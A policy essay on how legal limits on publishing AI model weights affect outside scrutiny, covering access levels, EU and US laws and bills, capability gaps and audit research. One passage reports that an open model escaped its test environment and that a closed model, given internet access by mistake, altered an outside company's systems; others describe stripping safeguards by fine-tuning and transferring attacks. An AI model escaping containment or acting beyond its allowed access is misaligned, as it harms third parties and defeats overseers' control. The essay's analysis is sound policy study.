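# How restrictions on open-weight release affect outside scrutiny and public accountability of AI models

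## Open weights, closed models and the ways outsiders examine them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, study it and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through services that the developer or its partners run. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, and Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

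Some governments have passed or proposed release restrictions, meaning legal duties, conditions or bans that make publishing weights more expensive, slower, riskier or impossible. Supporters rely largely on two facts set out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards much more easily than a closed model's. Opponents answer that restrictions also shut out the academics, journalists and campaigners who find faults in AI models, which makes developers less accountable. That objection combines several claims, any of which could be false.

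### What "open" covers

People often call any downloadable model "open source", which overstates what the public gets. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone may use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share if they describe it fully.

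Few releases meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds none with the data recipe that the definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it had little motive to make the field look worse than it is. Mozilla also describes an exception, a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code together.

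*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data. A tester who has only the weights might establish that a model rates CVs with foreign names lower, but would still have to guess which training data caused this. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) rejects the split between open and closed, and instead divides an AI system into seven components, each of which can be more or less open. The components include the weights, the system prompts (standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation) and the records of how the system performs in operation. Someone who downloads the weights can examine the model, but may learn little about the service that a company has built around it.

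### What a person can do with each kind of model

The most basic way to test a model doesn't require its weights. Anyone with an account can send prompts to a closed model and read the replies, in a chat application or through an API, a programming interface that lets testers send thousands of inputs automatically. This is called black-box access because testers see only the inputs and outputs. It is enough to answer many questions, such as whether a model gives men and women different advice about asking for a pay rise.

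Output probabilities give a tester somewhat more information than the text alone. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, while a person who has the weights can read the probabilities of all of them. These can show how close a model came to responding differently. For example, two models may both refuse to explain how to make a poison, though one gave the refusal a probability of 99.9% and the other 60%.

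White-box access means being able to read and alter a model's weights and its internal activity, which is the set of intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from these numbers. For example, they might find a pattern that appears whenever the model handles a false statement, suppress it, and see whether the answer changes.

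Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, is useful for examining models as well as building them. If a few hours of fine-tuning restore an ability that the developer's safety training seemed to have removed, the safety training had only hidden it. Some developers offer fine-tuning of closed models through an API, but they choose the method and can refuse the data.

Finally, a person who has downloaded a model can keep a fixed copy. Providers of closed models change them and sometimes deprecate a version, meaning they announce that it will be withdrawn. Once that version is shut down, nobody outside can repeat a measurement made on it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists among the benefits of open weights a dependable base that providers cannot change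 or deprecate.

| What an outsider can do | Closed model, chat application | Closed model, API | Open-weight model | Open-source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read output probabilities | No | Sometimes, in part | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect internal activity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune | No | Sometimes, on the developer's terms | Yes | Yes |
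| Keep a fixed copy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trace behaviour to training data | No | No | Rarely | To a large extent |

A "yes" in the table means that the form of release allows the action, though outsiders may still lack the means to carry it out. *When Openness Fails* (2025) gives the case of a model that meets every formal test of openness but that outsiders cannot modify, because chip prices or export controls keep the necessary computers out of reach. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They mean this as partial reassurance about attackers, but the same requirements apply to auditors.

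### Disclosure, examination and having to answer

Transparency is what a developer discloses about a model and how it built the model. External scrutiny is the examination of a model by people who neither work for its developer nor need its permission to report what they find. An audit is a structured examination against a stated question or standard. Accountability goes further than transparency or scrutiny by requiring the developer to explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences.

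A company can publish its models' weights and disclose little else about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and the effects of their models. The average was about 41. Developers of open models tended to score higher than developers of closed ones, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential publishers of weights, averaged 30. The index measures what companies disclose, not what outsiders can learn by testing the weights themselves, so a low-scoring company's models may still receive thorough scrutiny.

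Scrutiny can reveal a flaw without anyone having to answer for it. Suppose a letting agent ranks applicants for flats with software that a small firm made by fine-tuning an open-weight model. A student downloads the model and shows that it marks down people who mention a disability. She publishes her test, and others confirm the result. The agent says he bought the product in good faith, the software firm says the fault was already in the model, and the developer, in another country, points to a licence that disclaims all liability. Unless the law holds one of the three responsible, nobody has to explain the flaw to the rejected applicants or put it right, even though it is public knowledge.

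The software firm in this example is a downstream developer, meaning one that adapts or builds on a model that another developer released. Such firms make it harder to assign responsibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as an open question who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

Advocates of openness sometimes overlook the difference between finding a fault and holding a developer accountable for it. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, write that open-weight models are subject to "external accountability" in a way that closed models are not. The benefits they list are independent scrutiny, a broader pool of evaluators and more realistic simulated attacks. These help people find faults but don't oblige a developer to respond. Özcan and colleagues give a counterexample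 from 2025, when Meta published the weights of its most advanced models to date without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

### From a legal duty to a loss of accountability

The claim that release restrictions weaken accountability runs through five steps:

1. A legal duty burdens open release.
2. Developers respond by publishing fewer weights, publishing them later, or publishing weaker models.
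3. Outsiders lose access that they would otherwise have had.
4. Outsiders do less research, or worse research.
5. Developers answer for less.

A legal duty on AI developers may burden closed models as heavily as open ones, exempt most open models, or require only documents that a large company already produces. It may also require scrutiny directly. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended compelling audits and disclosures where appropriate, including from developers of closed models. Such a rule could reduce the number of public releases while giving some outsiders more information than they had before.

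Developers also won't necessarily react as the argument predicts. Some have commercial reasons to publish weights that outweigh the cost of complying, and others are outside the law's jurisdiction. A developer may also stop publishing weights for reasons unrelated to the law. After years of releasing Llama weights, Meta offered its Muse Spark model only through an API in April 2026, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. Anyone comparing the number of releases before and after a new law has to account for such changes in strategy.

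Even if developers do release the weights of fewer models, outsiders might lose little access. Copies of earlier models stay in circulation, and a model from another company or country may serve just as well. Developers can also grant access privately, for instance to embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators given nearly the same access as employees under agreed terms. A university group that could not afford to run a very large model loses little directly when its weights stay private, though it may lose the findings of a richer group that could have run it.

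How much restrictions on open weights hinder research depends on the research question. Researchers can study biased answers through an API, but much interpretability work requires more access and relies heavily on open models. AISI says that some of its own safety research also needs access to weights. Findings from an older open model may or may not apply to a newer closed one.

The student in the letting example shows why the last step is doubtful. If nobody with power over a developer was acting on outsiders' findings, losing those findings changes little for accountability. A developer can also be held to account without anyone examining the weights, through a court order for internal documents or an employee's testimony.

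### Release decisions from GPT-2 to DeepSeek R1

The modern argument over release dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It published the smallest of four versions at once, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. According to NTIA, this kind of staged release is meant to leave time for safety research and to let risks at one stage become apparent before access widens. OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

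In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of Llama, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted the files online. Limited distribution lasts only as long as every recipient keeps the weights private. Meta abandoned this approach in July 2023, when it let the public download Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The Llama models do not normally count as open source because their licences carry restrictions and Meta leaves out the training code.

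In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well on several benchmarks as OpenAI's o1, then among the best closed models. Its release made it much harder for governments to assume that the leading open-weight models would come from American companies within reach of American law.

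### The gap in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. According to Mozilla's figures for August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

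Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 with an index that puts older and newer models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model appears; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. They also leave out unreleased models, so the gap with the most capable models in existence is probably longer.

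Estimates of the gap in hacking ability, which worries governments most, are somewhat higher. AISI reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI regards as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but it used a different index, so its higher estimate does not show that the gap widened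 over the summer.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can vary by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, but by Raschka's measure R1 was 130 days behind, while Llama 3.1, released six months earlier, was only 71 days behind.

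By these estimates, the models whose weights anyone can inspect are about as capable as the best closed models were three to ten months earlier. Outsiders have at most black-box access to today's leading closed models, unless the developer grants more.

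## What laws and bills require of developers who publish weights

The claim that restrictions weaken accountability assumes that the law burdens open release, which the legal texts only partly support. The European Union's AI Act and the California and New York laws on advanced models do not forbid developers to publish weights. They mostly require documents and tests, which an open developer can supply about as easily as a closed one. Bills before Congress contain heavier burdens, as did a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

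Some kinds of legal duty burden open release more than others. A developer that publishes weights can still disclose information, and it can test a model or seek approval before release, though approval may be delayed or never granted. But it can't monitor or shut down copies that other people hold, so duties that require control after release are hard to meet for open models. Bans on using or hosting a model restrict its users, including the people who examine it.

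### Which developers the rules cover

Most of the rules select models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, a rough guide to capability. The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates all general-purpose models and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026 that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, also uses 10²⁶.

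| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Training operations | What brings further duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Over 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Systemic-risk status |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ | Annual revenue over $500 million |
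| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Over 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; more duties above $5 billion and $10 billion |

Some important open releases fall below these thresholds. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters the model uses per token, times the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold and below the American ones. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the European threshold. R1, the release that most unsettled governments, would therefore have fallen below all of these thresholds, although the European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold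 as a systemic risk.

The obligations of downstream developers are less clear. The July FRONTIER text adds the operations of the original training run to those of any later fine-tuning. A firm that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a frontier open-weight model might therefore count as having trained a frontier model itself, and have to publish a report on it. But the bill defines a developer by the computing power that the developer used, which suggests the firm would not count. The Commission's guidelines for the AI Act make someone who modifies a model legally responsible as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

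### Disclosure

The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, provide information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two requirements do not apply to developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The reason, according to a recital to the Act, is that such publication already makes a model highly transparent.

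The transparency scores in the previous section cast doubt on that reason, because DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba published weights but disclosed less than the average company. Developers covered by the exemption must still publish a summary of their training data. Of all the duties, this one helps outsiders most, because a tester who finds a bias can use the summary to start looking for its cause.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer also loses it by charging for the model or restricting who may use it. Meta's Llama licences require any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, so those models don't qualify.

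SB 53 has no exemption for open models, but its duties make one less necessary. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it makes a new model available, and large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly called this "a very light-touch approach". The framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights. Without that word, publishing weights would have looked like a security failure. The July FRONTIER text has a similar clause about "nonpublic" weights.

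SB 53 also gives outside findings a legal use. It forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. If a company reports that its model can't help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and a university group shows that a day of fine-tuning restores the ability, the attorney general can compare the company's public statement with the group's result. The group might never have found the discrepancy with only black-box access, so open weights help outsiders test the claims that disclosure rules produce.

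California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and New York will give them 72 hours. An open developer discovers little of what happens on other people's computers, so it can easily obey such rules, but regulators will learn less from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws require actual harm before an event counts as an incident, while a federal draft from June 2026 did not.

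The July FRONTIER text is looser still. It counts any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights as an incident, and doesn't limit this clause to nonpublic weights. Under a literal reading, a developer would have to report an incident if a hobbyist altered its open-weight model in breach of the licence. This is probably a drafting mistake, but it would be a nuisance for anyone publishing weights under a restrictive licence.

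Elsewhere, the same text is drafted more carefully for open release. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing weights. If a company already offers the model through an API, releasing the weights later can be a "substantial modification", which would require a second public report. Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation is not deployment, so a developer could share its weights with academic evaluators before launch without having to publish a report.

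According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026), those reports would have to cover a model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Developers could redact trade secrets and material bearing on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These categories are broad enough that the developer of a closed model could withhold much of what an independent tester would want to know. A developer who publishes weights could redact the same material, but anyone who doubted its account could rerun the tests.

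### Testing and approval before release

An open developer can test a model before release just as a closed one can, because it still holds the weights, but passing the tests is harder. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning, and developers should take their release strategy into account. A closed developer can meet this standard partly by monitoring its users and refusing some fine-tuning requests, but an open developer has to build protection into the weights, and users have usually been able to remove it.

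In other respects the Code accommodates open release. Developers no longer have to secure a model's weights under the Code once they publish them. They must give independent evaluators access to their models, and can do so by publishing the weights. Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the Code, but Meta refused in July 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

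The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later, and models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. For closed models, this allows a kind of examination that the public otherwise couldn't get, though the experts would work for the Commission and wouldn't choose their own questions.

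In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the federal government not to restrict open weights immediately, because it found too little evidence to justify limits or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that officials gather and evaluate evidence and keep the ability to act. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to release open models.

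By mid-2026, US officials were influencing individual model launches. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which the Center for American Progress sees as formalising a practice of government approval. In August the administration introduced a nominally voluntary review programme whose terms are mostly secret. According to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, both Chinese and American.

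For now, the burden of informal federal review falls on closed models. Developers of open models avoid a possible delay, but their models go without a government test that might have found problems. The public gains little from the review of closed models either, unless the government or the companies publish the results.

Three proposals before Congress would write testing into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them as they stood on 4 December:

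- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would set up a licensing system. A developer of an advanced model would need approval before releasing it, and would rely on independent verification organisations for the tests.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
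- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards.

A fourth text may come from the Senate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on September negotiations among senators. They were discussing whether to require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and whether to let the government block certain releases. A company could contest a block in court. The senators had not settled who would test the models.

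CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. At that time OpenAI did not publish the weights of its current language models, and a licence requirement would have been a greater burden on rivals that did.

An approval rule with the same terms for open and closed models would probably be stricter on open ones in practice. Officials can withdraw approval of a closed model if problems appear, but they cannot undo the publication of weights, so they have reason to ask for more evidence or more time before allowing it. The compromise that OpenAI accepted, a preview for trusted partners, also works poorly with weights because they can leak, as the first Llama's did. A developer could offer a model through an API first and publish the weights after some months of experience. Researchers would still get the weights eventually, but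 open models would lag further behind closed ones.

How much outsiders gain from mandatory testing depends on who can read the results. Government evaluators working inside a company may see earlier versions of a model, internal records and plans, none of which are included in published weights. But they report to their department. If their findings stay there, officials can use them to hold the developer to account, but journalists, rival researchers and people harmed by the model cannot. A rule requiring the evaluators' report to be published, with narrow redactions, would partly solve this problem.

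### Duties that assume continuing control

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the best-known attempt to regulate advanced models through their developers' control over them. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before passing it in late August. As introduced, it required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, including all copies and derivatives, which no developer who had published weights could have done. The final bill limited shutdown to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer who had published weights would have had to shut down the model on its own servers, but not copies that other people controlled.

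The clauses on derivative models changed less. In the first version, the original developer could be held responsible for a modified copy no matter how much someone else had retrained it. The final version moved responsibility to the downstream developer if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Otherwise, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Almost all fine-tuning costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have kept responsibility for nearly every modified copy.

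The clause called for reasonable care, not a guarantee, and a developer can test before release how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. If the model had no dangerous abilities even without them, the developer could publish with confidence. If it did, and the safeguards could be removed in an afternoon, a court might well have found the release unreasonable. The clause therefore threatened the publication of dangerous models in particular. But no court had yet ruled on how dangerous a model had to be, or how easily its safeguards had to come off, for its release to be unreasonable, so a cautious legal department might have advised against publishing any model that came close.

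Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes his objection to a solution not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53, which followed a year later, has no shutdown duty or derivative-model clause.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the weights are already public, the developer may be able to take down only its own files. The July FRONTIER text would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Such an order could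 stop a developer from publishing weights. After publication, it would still bind the developer, but other people could keep running their copies.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. With a closed model, it is usually clear who the developer is and what the model did, because the model runs on the company's servers. With an open model, someone may have removed the safeguards and added new instructions to the copy that caused the harm, and the logs may be on the computer of someone unwilling to share them.

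A liability rule could also have helped the rejected applicants in the letting example. If it held the agent, the software firm or the original developer responsible, the applicants could use the student's published test as evidence in a lawsuit, and the court could order the defendant to hand over internal documents. But a rule that always held the original developer responsible would give that developer a strong reason to stop publishing weights. How well liability serves accountability depends largely on whether the law divides it according to what each party changed.

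Neither the account by Hashim and colleagues nor the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a ban on publishing weights, despite the charge that SAFE would end open release. In their announcement, the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Neither account mentions an exemption for open models or a limit on liability for copies that somebody else has altered.

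Open release could still end in practice if the safety standards required safeguards that no user could remove, or if developers were liable for every modified copy of their models. The charge is better understood as a prediction about how officials would write those standards and how courts would assign blame. It may prove right for the most capable models. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would give developers some time to see how the standards were developing.

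Another provision of SAFE could affect open developers if officials read it broadly. Under it, CAISI could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues connect this to fully automated AI research, which developers do internally. A rule limited to that research would not affect open release, but no open developer could meet an oversight requirement that covered every copy in use.

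### Bans on use, hosting and export

Export law is the most obvious tool for keeping weights away from foreign rivals, but so far it has tended to favour publication. American export regulations generally don't apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send certain weights to a partner abroad, but not to publish them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

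The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to control exports of AI systems. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. Critics read the import ban as covering even people who only downloaded a Chinese model. Under that reading, the ban would have hindered a laboratory studying R1 far more than any disclosure duty.

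The argument returned in the summer of 2026, when, according to MacCarthy, some administration officials suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories, and that OpenAI and Google joined some days later. Most of those involved had a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Anthropic has released no open-weight models.

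In November the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report recommends keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The proposed limits apply to use, so a university could still download and examine Kimi or GLM. They might affect a laboratory that does research under a federal contract, depending on how Congress wrote them.

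Lawmakers can restrict government use of a model and still let agencies study it. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from China and some other countries, but would let them make exceptions for research and evaluation. These exceptions are useful because a government that distrusts a model has more reason to let competent people examine it.

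MacCarthy proposes a stricter measure, a ban on hosting open models that have failed a safety assessment. To the usual objection that weights spread across the world within minutes, he replies that most people download models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law reaches all of these companies. He expects a ban to push dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary businesses.

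He may be right about ordinary businesses. But researchers use the same platforms and care more about staying within the law than criminals do. After a hosting ban, a graduate student studying why a model failed its assessment would need a lawful copy and a lawful place to run it. Only the assessment before the ban adds scrutiny, and it can be separated from the ban. A government could publish the assessment, ban commercial hosting and license copies to research institutions.

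### Should open models be exempt?

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should follow what a person or company knows and controls. Open development frequently has no single firm that makes a product, distributes it and can govern what happens afterwards, though lawmakers often assume one. His example is a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts.

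California legislators revised the law so that it no longer covers those who distribute an operating system under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it. The large companies still have to supply the age signal. Slater takes this as evidence that safety and openness can coexist when technically informed people help draft the law. The case is encouraging but easy, since a Linux distribution without an age signal can't help anyone build a weapon. With the most capable models, the harm that worries legislators may come from the copies that the developer doesn't control.

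MacCarthy starts from that worry. He opposes a ban on open models but sees no reason to excuse them from review, because they can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. According to cybersecurity researchers, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. During testing of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta, a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access, and it reached and altered an outside company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy finds it absurd that publishing the weights should exempt the new version from the testing its predecessor needed.

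That point is hard to dispute, but his reply to the objection that users can strip safeguards out of open models is weaker. He answers that people can also defeat closed models' safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs). They can, but a closed developer can notice suspicious fine-tuning, close the account and fix the weakness for everyone, while an open developer can do none of this for copies already downloaded. This is a reason to test open models with their safeguards removed, since some users will run them that way.

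Slater and MacCarthy disagree less than their headlines suggest. Slater says that openness should not bring exemption from regulation, and his principle supports disclosure as well as testing before release, when the developer has full control of the model and knows more about it than anyone else. The principle counts against requiring developers to monitor other people's computers, but MacCarthy's essay doesn't depend on such a requirement. Both could accept a rule that made Meta test and report on an open version of Muse Spark exactly as it would a closed one.

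They would be more likely to differ over modifications that a developer can foresee. A company that publishes weights doesn't know who will remove the safeguards, but it can be almost certain that someone will. If "knowledge" includes that near-certainty, Slater's principle permits regulators to hold the company responsible for releasing a model whose underlying abilities are dangerous. If it means knowledge of a particular user and a particular misuse, the company has almost no responsibility after publication. SB 1047's reasonable-care clause followed the first reading. The choice of reading may determine whether anyone publishes the weights of models near the frontier, but it matters little for ordinary models, because removing their safeguards exposes nothing very dangerous.

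Exempting open models from disclosure duties also hurts the outsiders the exemption is meant to help, because they lose training-data summaries, risk assessments and test reports that would help them decide what to examine. Small developers have a good claim to relief, and the revenue and computing thresholds already exempt many of them. The case for exempting a company the size of Meta or Alibaba from disclosure is weak.

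### The First Amendment

In the United States, rules on publishing weights may also regulate speech. Courts have extended First Amendment protection to computer source code, most clearly in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online. That protection may not extend to weights, because programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, whereas weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can read in the ordinary sense. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless.

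If courts treated weights as speech, the form of a rule would matter as much as its aim. Courts are most suspicious of laws that require official permission before speaking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER text have several of these features: a written basis, expiry dates, an expedited hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, and review in federal court. A general licensing system such as MONITOR's would be more open to legal challenge, because every covered developer would need permission, not only those whose models had given cause for alarm.

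## Experiments on how much an audit gains from deeper access

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can often still query the model through an API. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much access to the weights would help an audit by planting flaws in models and checking how often auditors with different kinds of access find them. The benefit varies a good deal with what the auditor is trying to find out.

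### The argument that black-box audits fall short

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It describes two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access reveals part of a model's inner workings, such as its output probabilities. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and runs the model, including training data, documentation and internal test results.

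Nobody can try every input to a language model, so querying it can reveal faults but cannot prove that it has none. An auditor with the weights can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working with an open model, then found that the attacks also worked on those closed models. An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities.

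The paper's example of what interpretability adds is a test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it did or didn't pander to a user's politics. With white-box access, she can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. Finding no difference would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander than any number of conversations, though a more sensitive test might still find one.

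Outside-the-box information, such as training records and internal test reports, probably matters most for accountability because it shows what a developer knew and what it decided to do. Publishing the weights does not disclose this information.

Casper and colleagues rely on earlier studies of separate techniques and don't compare auditors with different levels of access on the same task. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They also see advantages in it, because black-box tests work on any kind of model, avoid some of the risks of deeper access, and show how the system behaves in practice.

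### A game with a hidden objective

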